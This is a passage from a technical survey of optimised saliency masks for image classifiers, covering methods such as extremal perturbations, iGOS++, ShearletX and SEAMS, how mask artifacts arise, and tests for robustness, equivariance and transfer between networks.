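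Smoothness comes from the way the method builds the mask. Ordinary blurring averages neighbouring values, so a single 1 surrounded by zeros sinks below 1 and the mask can't fully reveal a small spot. Fong and colleagues use max-convolution instead. The optimiser adjusts a coarse auxiliary mask $\bar m$, and the final mask is

$$m(u)=\max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v),$$

where $k$ is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. In one dimension, take a bump with values 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and an auxiliary mask of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Max-convolution gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, whereas averaging with the same bump gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.

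Fong and colleagues prove that the mask never changes faster from one pixel to the next than the bump does. Each auxiliary value contributes a copy of the bump, scaled by at most 1, and the maximum of several curves can't be steeper than the steepest of them. This limit always holds, whereas an optimiser can accept a higher TV penalty if the rest of the objective improves enough. The proof covers the exact maximum, but the program uses a smoothed version because the exact one would pass gradients to only a few auxiliary values at a time.

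The last step is a sweep over areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with a separate optimisation for each. The method reports the smallest area whose mask reaches a target score $f_0$:

$$a^*=\min\{a: f_c(\Phi(x_0;m_a))\ge f_0\}.$$

The target is normally the pre-softmax score of the full image. Fong and colleagues call the resulting mask extremal because no smaller mask in the family should reach the target. This one mask therefore summarizes the effect of many others.

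This holds only if the optimiser finds the best mask for each area, which gradient descent can't guarantee. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* compares the optimiser I-GOS with beam search, which keeps a short list of promising combinations of cells on a 7 by 7 grid and extends each one. In about 80% of 5,000 ImageNet images, beam search found a region covering at most 20% of the picture that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. Masks from I-GOS did clearly worse. The comparison didn't include extremal perturbations, but they use the same kind of local search, so the smallest mask they find may not be the smallest possible.

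### The porcupine

For a photograph of a porcupine, the classifier's score was higher when the best mask left only about 15% of the picture visible than when the entire photograph was shown. When Fong and colleagues instead blurred the region the mask had selected and kept the rest, the score fell, and with about 20% of the picture blurred it was close to the score for a completely blurred picture. The region therefore mattered both when it was kept and when it was removed, but it is odd that hiding about 85% of the picture raised the score.

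The hidden part may have contained evidence against "porcupine", like the negative pixels in the four-pixel example. The mask would then mark real evidence but overstate how strongly the full image supports the label.

The blur itself may also have contributed to the score, since animal photographs often show a sharp animal in front of an out-of-focus background, and the mask produces the same look. Repeating the test with noise or inpainted content instead of blur would help separate this effect from that of hiding counter-evidence, which should be similar with each fill-in.

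Selection probably contributes too, because the optimiser picks the highest-scoring of an enormous number of masks, and any accidental effect that raises a mask's score makes it more likely to be picked. The score before softmax also has no upper limit and doesn't depend on the other classes' scores, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability.

Fong and colleagues expected that hiding evidence would only lower the score. They checked whether larger masks always scored at least as high as smaller ones, and this held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. But the check only covered areas below $a^*$, where the mask hasn't yet reached the full image's score, so it doesn't measure how often masks exceed that score. With the six standard areas, an image whose $a^*$ is 10% has only one smaller area to check, so it passes automatically.

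### One mask for both games

The swirls on the espresso cup win the deletion game, but they would probably lose the preservation game, because a few swirls on a neutral background don't look like an espresso. Dabkowski and Gal therefore require a single mask to win both:

$$L(m)=\lambda_1 TV(m)+\lambda_2 A(m)-\log f_c(\Phi(x_0;m))+\lambda_3 f_c(\Phi(x_0;1-m))^{\lambda_4}.$$

The first two terms penalise roughness and the average mask value $A(m)$, which measures how much the mask keeps. The third is small when the kept region alone gives a high class probability. The fourth applies the inverted mask and is small when the rest of the picture gives a low class probability. For ImageNet the weights are 10, 0.001 and 5, with an exponent of 0.3. The exponent keeps the fourth term's penalty substantial even when the probability from the rest of the picture is already low. At a probability of 0.01,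 the penalty is about 1.26 with the exponent and only 0.05 without it.

A mask that keeps the whole image also succeeds in both the preservation and deletion games, since nothing remains when the method removes the region it covers. Only the size term penalizes this mask, and with the published weight that penalty can never exceed 0.001. The tight masks in Dabkowski and Gal's examples must therefore depend heavily on the rest of their system, in which a second network learns to produce the masks.

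Khorram and two colleagues applied the same idea to masks optimised for one image at a time. They started from I-GOS, which *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) introduced for the deletion game. I-GOS computes gradients at several points on a straight line between the photograph and a grey or heavily blurred version of it, then combines them into one step. The class score is known to be low for the grey or blurred version, so the combined step is less likely to lead the optimiser into a poor local solution. But I-GOS still uses the deletion game's objective, which rewards artifacts.

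Khorram, Lawson and Li, in *iGOS++*, optimise one mask for deletion and one for preservation. They multiply the two pixel by pixel and apply the penalties for size and roughness to the product. For a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, revealing the top 6% of pixels gave the classifier 99.2% confidence with iGOS++ and 1.4% with I-GOS. Removing the top pixels lowered the score quickly with both methods, so the deletion game alone would not have shown the difference.

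Broader results agree with the bulbul example. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports the insertion score, which is the area under the curve of the class score as pixels are restored in order of claimed importance. iGOS++ raised this score from 66% to 73% for masks of 7 by 7 values, and from 59% to 72% for masks of 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. Some improvement is unsurprising because iGOS++ optimises almost the same quantity. The larger gain at higher resolution is more informative because finer masks leave more room for artifacts.

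Khorram and colleagues also tried iGOS++ on an adversarial image that the classifier labelled "Persian cat". As they restored pixels, the cat score rose only at the end. No small region supported the label, though a deletion curve could have suggested that one did.

Their roughness penalty takes the photograph into account:

$$BTV(m)=\sum_u e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta .$$

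Here $\nabla$ is the difference between neighbouring values, and $I$ is the photograph. Where the photograph has a uniform colour, the exponential equals 1 and any change in the mask receives the full penalty. Where the colour jumps by $2\sigma$, the penalty falls to about 2% of that. This allows sharp mask edges along an object's outline but discourages them within areas of similar colour, such as an animal's fur, which helps at a resolution of 224 by 224. However, the penalty also draws the mask towards outlines regardless of what the classifier uses, so a mask that follows an object's contour is weaker evidence that the contour mattered.

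### What the limits cost

Coarse masks miss evidence that occupies a small area. In the chest X-rays where iGOS++ marked the printed characters, Grad-CAM's low-resolution map highlighted only the chest in general. A user who saw only that map might have concluded that the network was relying on the lungs.

A fixed area causes a different problem. If an object fills 1% of a picture and the mask must keep 5%, the optimiser has to place the other 4% outside the object, wherever that raises the score most. The smallest standard area in extremal perturbations equals a square about 50 pixels wide in a picture of 224 by 224. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many small objects, Fong and colleagues had to reduce the area to 1.8%, or a square about 30 pixels wide. They measured how often the highest point of a map fell on the object. With VGG16 on COCO, extremal perturbations scored 51.5%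 and Grad-CAM 54.2%. On PASCAL VOC, where objects are larger, extremal perturbations did better, with 88.0% against 86.6%.

A small mask also shows only one way to recognise the object. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that about 30% of ImageNet images have several sufficient regions that share at most one of the 49 grid cells. In the paper's user study, participants saw several such regions at once, together with the effect of removing parts of them. Their accuracy in predicting the network's response to partly hidden images rose from 57% to 86%, though they took 70% longer. Single maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS brought no significant improvement.

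Most methods also depend on weights chosen by hand. Fong and Vedaldi's usual weights are 0.0001 for size and 0.01 for smoothness, but their espresso example used a tenth of each. Extremal perturbations avoid this trade-off, but the user still chooses the width of the bump, the list of areas and the target score. Changing the settings moderately to see whether the marked region persists is a useful check for any of these methods.

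### Masking edges and textures instead of pixels

Smooth masks can't separate a pattern the classifier uses from an irrelevant one in almost the same place. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a child playing a harp. A smooth mask that keeps the strings also keeps much of the child behind them.

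Kolek and colleagues' solution is to fade out an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels, then convert the result back into a picture. A wavelet is a small wave-like pattern with a position, a size and one of three directions. Any photograph equals a coarse version of itself plus a sum of many wavelets, each multiplied by a number called a coefficient. Their main method, ShearletX, replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and come in many orientations, so a few of them can describe a long edge.

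The optimiser searches for a mask that keeps the class probability high with few coefficients and little visible content. An earlier wavelet method, CartoonX, had no penalty on visible content and left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. Adding this penalty to CartoonX gives WaveletX, the simpler of the two new methods.

Both methods rely on a theorem that masking coefficients can't create edges where the original image had none, so neither penalises roughness. A pixel mask with a sharp boundary across an empty sky creates a new edge, but the sky has almost no fine wavelet coefficients, and masking can only shrink them. An edge produces coefficients that stay large at ever finer scales. Smooth regions stay smooth because multiplying their coefficients by numbers between 0 and 1 can't make them decay more slowly across scales.

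The theorem applies to idealised images with unlimited resolution, so Kolek and colleagues also measured invented edges in real ones. Their hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appear in the explanation but not in the photograph, divided by the number of edge pixels in the photograph. They tested 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had extremely high scores, and one produced an artificial barn. Extremal perturbations scored close to zero. ShearletX and WaveletX scored somewhat higher, but their highest scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks.

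Kolek and colleagues also divide the share of class probability an explanation retains by the share of image information it retains. ShearletX clearly beat extremal perturbations on this ratio. When information was measured by entropy, however, the unconstrained masks scored highest, even though they create artificial edges. The ratio is therefore only useful alongside a check for artifacts.

Under the theorem, the optimiser can't invent edges, but it can still produce a trivial explanation by choosing among real ones. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 49 shearlet coefficients per pixel, which gives the optimiser about 3.2 million values to choose from. When the classifier MobileNetV3Small misclassified clothes hangers as a crab, ShearletX produced a picture in which Kolek and colleagues recognised a crab. The classifier may have responded to that shape, or the optimiser may have assembled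 it from the many available lines while searching for "crab". Running the same search for a label the classifier rejected would help to distinguish between these explanations. The theorem also describes the clean result shown to the user, whereas the classifier receives noise in place of the faded coefficients during optimisation.

ShearletX took 54 seconds per image with MobileNetV3Small, compared with 8 for WaveletX, 12 for extremal perturbations and 0.13 for Grad-CAM. ShearletX's two penalty weights are also chosen by hand.

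### Mask optimisers of 2025 and 2026

Two recent methods show that there is still no agreement on whether a mask needs a smoothness constraint. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* keeps one but lets it vary across the picture. In its method, MaRC, each pixel $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the mask value at pixel $j$ is

$$m_j=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big),$$

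where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the two pixels and the sigmoid squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The objective rewards large widths, which spread a weight over many neighbours. The optimiser can still choose a narrow width where a sharp boundary improves the rest of the objective, which a mask enlarged from 28 by 28 doesn't allow.

MaRC also combines the preservation and deletion objectives and penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. For ResNet-101, it averages the objective over black, white and mean-coloured backgrounds, so a mask's contrast with any one colour does little to improve the objective. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it uses only blur, because the transformer often associated plain colours with particular classes.

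The test used 500 ImageNet photographs and measured the average loss of class probability when only the top-ranked 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the pixels remained. On ResNet-101, the loss was 0.196 for MaRC, 0.260 for Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 masks and 0.197 for Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16, it was 0.139, 0.174 and 0.161 respectively. MaRC improves on Fong and Vedaldi's masks, but on ResNet-101 it is about equal to Grad-CAM, which needs no optimisation and takes far less time than MaRC's one minute per image.

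It is also unclear which part of MaRC prevents artifacts, because the experiments that removed one part at a time used only text. For a classifier of film reviews, leaving out the deletion game reduced the effect of removing the marked words from 0.518 to 0.304. Leaving out the reward for large widths raised this effect slightly, to 0.535, but reduced the overlap with passages people marked from 0.163 to 0.091. In that experiment, smoothness made the explanation more like a human's but not more effective. The size weight also differs between the two image models, at 0.6 for ResNet-101 and 0.25 for ViT-B/16.

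*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called SEAMS, mainly on vision transformers. SEAMS looks for a compact mask that keeps a chosen output, such as the class probability, close to its value on the original photograph. It adjusts one value per pixel and has no smoothness penalty, relying instead on a budget and on a fill-in that keeps changing. Wagner and colleagues had already done without smoothing by limiting activations inside the network.

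The budget makes pixels compete. Each pixel has a positive strength $u$, and the mask is

$$m=\operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\operatorname{mean}(u)},\,0,\,1\Big),$$

where clipping cuts off values above 1 and the optimiser adjusts $\alpha$ at a price. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.25 and four pixels all have strength 1. Each then gets a mask value of 0.25. If the first rises to 13, it gets 0.81 and the others fall to 0.06. The competition leaves most values near 0 or 1, which works against faint patterns spread over the whole picture.

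SEAMS fills hidden pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy of the photograph and a distractor, which is another copy that it rotates, swirls, recolours and partly covers. It draws four new distractors at every step and randomly transforms the finished composite, so a pattern that depends on exact contrast with one background is unlikely to work on the next.

Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with the older optimisers by keeping the top 10% of pixels and estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours. On ViT-B/16, the average class probability was 74.2% for SEAMS, 42.8% for iGOS++ and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. When they instead removed the most important pixels first, iGOS++ did best, with an average probability over the removal curve of 27.4% (lower is better), compared with 39.7% for SEAMS and 44.4% for extremal perturbations. SEAMS uses only the preservation game, and removing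 a region that is sufficient by itself may leave other sufficient regions in the image. In pictures with several strawberries or monitors, SEAMS often marks just one or a few.

In the benchmark, SEAMS took about 49 seconds per image, extremal perturbations 40 and iGOS++ 22. Cutting the optimisation from 500 steps to 50 reduced the time to 5 seconds and, on the first 100 images, raised the probability when 10% of pixels were kept from 73.1% to 79.6%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer run gives a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. Overfitting to the optimiser's own fill-ins could also explain why the shorter run scored higher.

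Some SEAMS masks look like the output of an edge detector, so Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 photographs with all the network's weights randomised. Masks from the trained and randomised networks had a correlation of 0.28, and their marked regions overlapped by only 4%. Masks for two trained networks, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, had a correlation of 0.27 and an overlap of 13% when both preserved the class probability. Learned weights clearly affect the result, and the remaining correlation probably comes from the photograph.

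The SEAMS masks were also tested on networks that had played no part in the optimisation. An artifact fitted to one network should lose most of its effect on another. With 10% of the pixels kept, masks from ViT-S/16 gave an average probability of 58.8% on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. This small drop is weaker evidence against artifacts than it appears, because random scattered pixels reached 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, while a solid box in the centre reached only 17.4%. Missing pixels are easy to reconstruct from scattered neighbours, so some of SEAMS's score may come from how its pixels are spread out.

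Changing the fill-in had a larger effect. When the background changed from blurred to grey, the average class probability from the kept pixels fell from 0.934 to 0.682 across ten photographs. For a coucal, a bird related to the cuckoo, it fell from 1.000 to 0.261. Trędowicz and colleagues treat this drop as a measure of how much the mask relies on the blurred context, and they describe their masks as sufficient only together with the fill-in.

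## Requiring the explanation to survive transformations

Besides restricting what a mask can look like, designers can evaluate it on many slightly different images instead of one. Fong and Vedaldi derive this idea from their definition of an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier responds to certain inputs. If a region explains why a network recognises a robin, hiding that region should always lower the network's robin score. The explanation is good to the extent that this prediction is accurate.

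Their example of such a rule is that the classifier gives the same output for any two images that differ by a rotation of at most $\theta$ degrees. With $\theta=0$, the rule compares each image with itself, so it is always true but uninformative. The larger the angle for which the rule still holds, the more informative it is. A mask fitted to one composite image is close to the case of $\theta=0$, because it correctly predicts the score for that image but possibly for no other.

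### Averaging over small shifts

Fong and Vedaldi therefore replace the class score in the deletion game with an average over random shifts:

$$m^*=\underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\lambda_1\lVert\mathbf 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);m))\big].$$

The first two terms penalise size and roughness, as before. The last term is the expected class score when the photograph moves under the mask by a random offset $\tau$, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels in the experiments. The program moves the mask instead of the photograph, which changes their alignment in the same way.

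A linear classifier shows why shifting the mask works against fine patterns. Its average score over several shifts equals its score for the average of the shifted masks. Suppose a mask consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately 1 and 0. Over four sideways shifts, each one pixel apart, every pixel is visible twice and hidden twice. The average mask is therefore 0.5 everywhere, so the stripes do no better than a uniform half-transparent mask. A solid block 40 pixels wide keeps nearly all of its effect because 37 of its columns stay hidden at every shift.

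Real networks aren't linear, so a fine pattern could happen to work at several offsets, but this is much harder than working at one. If an artifact lowers a score of 0.95 to zero at one offset and does nothing at the other three, its average score is 0.71. A mask over a dog's face that gives 0.05 at every offset has a much lower average, so it is the better solution.

Coarser patterns survive these shifts. In stripes 8 pixels wide, five of every eight columns keep their full contrast. Fong and Vedaldi's masks consist of soft patches about 8 pixels wide, so the jitter moves them by less than half a patch. Their experiments use jitter together with these masks, and it is unclear how much the jitter adds.

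Larger shifts would suppress coarser patterns but also make the mask less precise. A mask must be 33 pixels wide to cover a 30-pixel-wide object at every offset from 0 to 3 pixels, and 60 pixels wide if the offsets go up to 30.

### Random fill-ins, scale, rotation and noise

The same expectation can include other random changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,t,\varepsilon}\big[f_c\big(t(m\,x_0+(1-m)\,a)+\varepsilon\big)\big].$$

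Here $a$ is a random fill-in, $t$ changes the scale, angle or position of the finished composite, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Rotating the composite keeps the mask aligned with the photograph, so it tests whether the effect depends on exact positions in the network's pixel grid. Rotating only the mask tests whether the effect depends on an exact match between the mask and the photograph, and a mask can pass one test but fail the other.

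Varying the fill-in does not prevent artifacts by itself. Fong and Vedaldi's mask with the swirls on the espresso cup was an artifact even though they optimised it jointly over constant colour, noise and blur. One likely reason, besides the weak penalties in that example, is that the mask's edges fall in the same places whatever the fill-in.

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) describes how I-GOS adds noise during optimisation to avoid adversarial masks. Even with this noise, its masks tended to break up features instead of covering them.

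### The test on 5,000 images

Fong and Vedaldi also tested whether finished masks still work after losing their fine detail. They blurred the masks further, then converted them to binary shapes at 20 thresholds from 0 to 0.95. They filled these shapes in 5,000 ImageNet images with a constant colour, noise or blur, although the optimiser had normally used only blur to create the masks. GoogLeNet's scores fell quickly with all three as the threshold rose and the shapes grew.

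This is good evidence that the masks' effect doesn't depend on half-transparent values, fine patterns or one particular fill-in. However, a higher threshold hides more of the picture, and hiding enough of any picture lowers the score. The test doesn't compare the masks with random shapes of the same area, so it doesn't show how much of the drop depends on hiding the right place.

A centred shape would be an even stricter comparison, since photographers tend to put the object in the middle. *AtomEx* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) measured how much of the area its method marked fell inside the object's bounding box. For beagles it was 95.0%, but a centred disc of the same area reached 95.7%. For school buses the method beat the disc, with 94.7% against 81.6%.

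Another of Fong and Vedaldi's experiments compares their masks with other saliency methods. For each method, they drew the tightest box around the marked region, blurred its contents and looked for the smallest box that removed a given share of the score. Their masks gave smaller boxes on average than the other methods for reductions of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. A plain box can't contain swirls, so this result is harder to attribute to artifacts. In one photograph of a truck, blurring a box based on the mask strongly lowered the score, whereas blurring the rear bumper, which a competing method had highlighted, raised it from 0.717 to 0.850.

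### Trying the mask on another classifier

A mask that exploits a peculiarity of one network's weights should fail on another network. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) tested this by training a network to produce masks that confuse a fixed ResNet-50, then showing the masked images to 20 other ResNet-50s with different starting weights and to 17 published networks from the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families.

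Most of these classifiers also failed on the masked images, but the images must still have contained enough of the object to identify it. Accuracy rose dramatically when Żołna and colleagues filled the holes with a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels. Networks with similar designs and the same training data probably share many weaknesses, including the confusion over scattered holes that Jain and colleagues found in ResNet-50. Requiring masks to transfer between networks therefore excludes artifacts specific to one network, but not those that work on many.

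Żołna and colleagues address this by continuing to train the classifier on both clean and masked images while the mask network learns. They also store earlier versions of the classifier, and at each step the mask network is trained to confuse one version drawn at random. Inpainting no longer restored the accuracy on these masked images, and the share of wrongly located objects fell from 53.5% to 36.1%. Using only the latest version of the classifier gave 36.5%, so most of the improvement came from letting the classifier adapt to the masks, and the stored versions added very little.

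A mask that works on many classifiers may also be a poor explanation of any one of them. Żołna and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every picture shows the same image twice, side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A correct mask for the first classifier covers the left half and has no effect on the second. A mask that confuses both must cover both halves, so it shows where the evidence is but not which evidence either classifier uses.

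Real networks differ in this way to some extent. Jiang and colleagues made saliency maps with one network and used them to reveal parts of 5,000 ImageNet images to another, a procedure they call cross-testing. To compare networks with different levels of confidence, they rescaled each score $s$ as

$$\bar s=\frac{s-b}{t-b},$$

where $t$ is the receiving network's average confidence on the original images and $b$ its average confidence on fully blurred ones. Older convolutional networks, transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that borrows from transformers, formed separate groups. Maps transferred better within a group than between groups. When a mask made for a ResNet fails on a transformer, the two networks may simply rely on different features. A second network with the same design and different starting weights makes a fairer test, although it is also more likely to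 share the first one's weaknesses.

### Three different demands

People often use "robust" or "invariant" for three demands that need separate tests.

| Demand | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The mask's effect survives | The position, fill-in or noise, while keeping the same mask | The class score stays low for deletion or high for preservation |
| The map moves with the image | The photograph, then computes a new map | The new map matches the old one after the same movement |
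| The map ignores a constant input shift | The numbers that encode every image, with a compensating change in the network | The new map is identical to the old one |

One can test the mask's effect by comparing its score during optimisation with its average score over new random transformations. These should include some kinds the optimiser never used, for the same reason a classifier needs a separate test set.

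The second demand is called equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, start from a classifier whose output doesn't change under a set $G$ of transformations, such as shifts. If $e(x)$ is the map for image $x$, they require $e(gx)=g\,e(x)$ for every $g$ in the set, and they measure how nearly this holds with

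$$\operatorname{Equiv}_G(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\operatorname{sim}\big(e(gx),\,g\,e(x)\big),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that agree up to a constant factor. Suppose the map of a four-pixel image is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the image moves one pixel to the right. The new map should be (0, 0, 0, 1). If it is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) instead, the similarity is 0.8.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on small pictures of clothing, using a convolutional network whose output stays the same when the picture is shifted and wraps around at the edges. Gradient SHAP, a method that compares the image with random reference images, gave a different map for a shifted T-shirt even though the predicted probability was identical. They conclude that the reference image must also stay the same under the transformation. In occlusion, the reference image is the fill-in, so a constant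 colour meets this condition but a fixed second photograph doesn't.

Equivariance is no defence against artifacts, however. If the fill-in is a constant colour, moving both the photograph and the mask moves the whole composite:

$$\Phi(gx;\,gm)=g\,\Phi(x;\,m).$$

A classifier that ignores shifts gives a masked image and its shifted copy the same score, whether the mask covers a real feature, such as a face, or creates an artifact, such as swirls on a cup. Shifting the image and mask together therefore can't be used to distinguish the two cases. It can reveal a fault in the explanation method, such as a coarse mask grid that stays in place while the object moves.

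The third demand comes from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017), which compares a network with a second one built to take the same inputs with a constant $s$ added. A first-layer unit computes $w^\top x+b$, so changing its bias to $b-w^\top s$ cancels the shift exactly. The two networks give identical outputs for corresponding images, so a reliable method should give identical maps.

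Kindermans and colleagues used handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for the first network and from −1 to 0 for the second. Plain gradients passed, giving the same explanation for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input failed, because the shift enters the map directly. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a reference image to the input, failed when the reference was zero and passed when it was the darkest value in the data. Even the darkest-value reference failed when the shift was a chequered pattern. Kindermans and colleagues also constructed a shift from a drawing of a cat, and the cat then appeared in several methods' explanations of a digit.

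The experiment did not include occlusion, but the same problem applies to a fill-in of zero. For the first network zero is the black background, while for the second it is white ink, so hiding a region paints a white patch onto the digit. The remedy is to shift the fill-in too:

$$m(x+s)+(1-m)(a+s)=\Phi(x;m)+s.$$

Every mask then has the same score in both networks. In practice, this means filling the masked region of the original photograph with a colour before any preprocessing, rather than with zeros afterwards. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies a related test, changing a network's parameters without changing its function. Occlusion with a sliding square passes that test automatically because it uses only the network's outputs.

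### When the model itself is not invariant

Requiring an explanation to survive transformations can also lead a tester to reject a correct one. If a network recognises a dog by its ears when the dog is on the left of a picture and by its muzzle when the dog is on the right, a faithful map has to highlight a different part of the dog when it moves. Convolutional networks can learn such differences when their last layers have separate weights for each position. In a vision transformer, even a small shift of the image changes the contents of every patch.

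Trędowicz and colleagues measured in *AtomEx* how well explanation maps survive image shifts, using ViT-B/16, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. After shifts of 2 and 4 pixels, the overlap between old and new maps was 0.41 to 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 0.23 to 0.31 for integrated gradients. But in one class, the classifier's decision stayed the same after a 4-pixel shift on only 37 of 43 images. On the other six the decision changed, so an unchanged map would be suspicious.

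Comparing maps only where the classifier's score hardly changes is a sensible precaution, but Crabbé and van der Schaar show that it doesn't fully solve the problem. They tracked a network as it trained on photographs and found that its predictions remained almost unchanged under rotations and reflections, while its gradients stopped moving with the image. Nearly equal outputs can come from different evidence, so a low equivariance score may reflect the model, the explanation method or both. An optimised mask can be tested by applying the same transformation to the original mask and scoring it on the transformed photograph. If that mask still scores well but the optimiser has found a different one, the image may contain several sufficient regions.

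*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) treats a map's failure to follow geometric transformations as a fault in the model, and trains the model to correct it. Retraining produces a different classifier, so the new maps do not explain the original one. Averaging maps over many transformations, after reversing the transformation on each map, does not change the model, but it can hide real changes in the evidence the model uses.

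The transformation must also preserve the image's meaning. When *AtomEx* shifts chest X-rays, it crops a different window from the larger image instead of filling the edge with a mirrored copy, because a reflected piece of lung could change the diagnosis.

### Stability measurements of 2026

Recent work mostly measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. A common score is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map under any input change within a small radius. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used it in a benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks. Max-sensitivity for Grad-CAM++ was 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, so a stability result for one kind of network is weak evidence about another.

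The benchmark also shows why low sensitivity is not enough. Attention rollout, which traces how a transformer's layers pass information between patches, was consistently stable, but its maps were nearly flat and located objects poorly. A completely flat map would have perfect stability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that smoothing a map lowers its max-sensitivity and pairs this score with infidelity, which measures how well the map predicts the classifier's response:

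$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the map and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the image. If the map predicts that a change will lower the score by 0.7 and the actual drop is 0.9, the squared error is 0.04. A flat map usually has a large error because it predicts the same drop for any two changes of equal total size.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes other measures, which compare the change in the map with the change in the input, the network's internal representations or its outputs. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on adversarial examples, and the networks' gradient maps changed less when the input contained noise. But the maps became less stable relative to the change in outputs. On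 CIFAR-10 this score rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. The experiments covered only gradient maps, so optimised masks might behave differently.

The ranking of networks by stability can also depend on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, which changes the model rather than the image. With LayerCAM, the overlap was higher for InceptionV3 (0.777) than for DenseNet201 (0.699). With Grad-CAM++, it was higher for DenseNet201 (0.690) than for InceptionV3 (0.643).

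### Adversarial patches

Even a perfect result under random transformations doesn't rule out an artifact. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a small picture $p$ to make classifiers report a chosen class $\hat y$ wherever it appears:

$$\hat p=\underset{p}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

The operator $A$ scales and rotates the patch by a random transformation $t$ and places it at a random location $l$ on a random photograph $x$. Taking the expectation over $t$, $l$ and $x$ is the same kind of averaging that is supposed to keep artifacts out of a mask, but the changes are far larger than a jitter of 3 pixels.

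Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19). They tested each patch size on 400 images, and the patches were much more effective than a picture of a real toaster. Patches trained on four of the networks also worked on the fifth. The attack still worked when the patch was printed. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but after they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

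Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way ImageNet assigns a single label to each picture. The network has to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object.

A mask has less freedom than a patch, since it can only mix the photograph with the fill-in. Robustness also requires a larger change. Changing one pixel of a 32 by 32 image can be enough to fool a classifier on that image, whereas a patch that works on unseen networks and photographs has to be much larger. Random transformations therefore increase the size penalty on artifacts, but a sufficiently strong artifact can still score better than a genuine explanation. Testing the occluder on clean images of other classes can help expose such an artifact, because it should change the output there too.

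## Comparing the explanation with the clean image

The classifier's response to the unedited image is a natural reference for judging a masked copy. If the copy produces activations in the network that the original did not, or if the classifier gives a label a much higher probability for the copy than for the original, the mask has probably added evidence.

### A limit on every neuron

Wagner and colleagues compare the masked image with the original photograph neuron by neuron. A neuron in a convolutional network adds up weighted values from the layer below and usually applies ReLU, a function that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which roughly measures how strongly a feature such as an edge or a wheel appears at one position. Their method, FGVis, lets the masked image activate each neuron no more strongly than the photograph did. The explanation should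 then contain only features that the photograph has in the same place.

Write $h(x)$ for a neuron's activation on the photograph $x$ and $h(e)$ for its activation on the explanation $e$, which is the masked image. The bounds are

$$b_l=\min(0,h(x)),\qquad b_u=\max(0,h(x)),$$

and the limit is $b_l\le h(e)\le b_u$. An activation can shrink towards zero, but it can't grow or change sign. The limit covers every layer except the final classification layer.

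A clipping step after each layer would enforce the bounds exactly, but it would also change the network the user wants to explain. FGVis leaves the network's outputs alone and edits only the gradient that guides the optimiser. If the gradient $\bar\gamma$ reaches a neuron from the layer above, the neuron passes on

$$\gamma=\bar\gamma\cdot[h(e)\le b_u]\cdot[h(e)\ge b_l],$$

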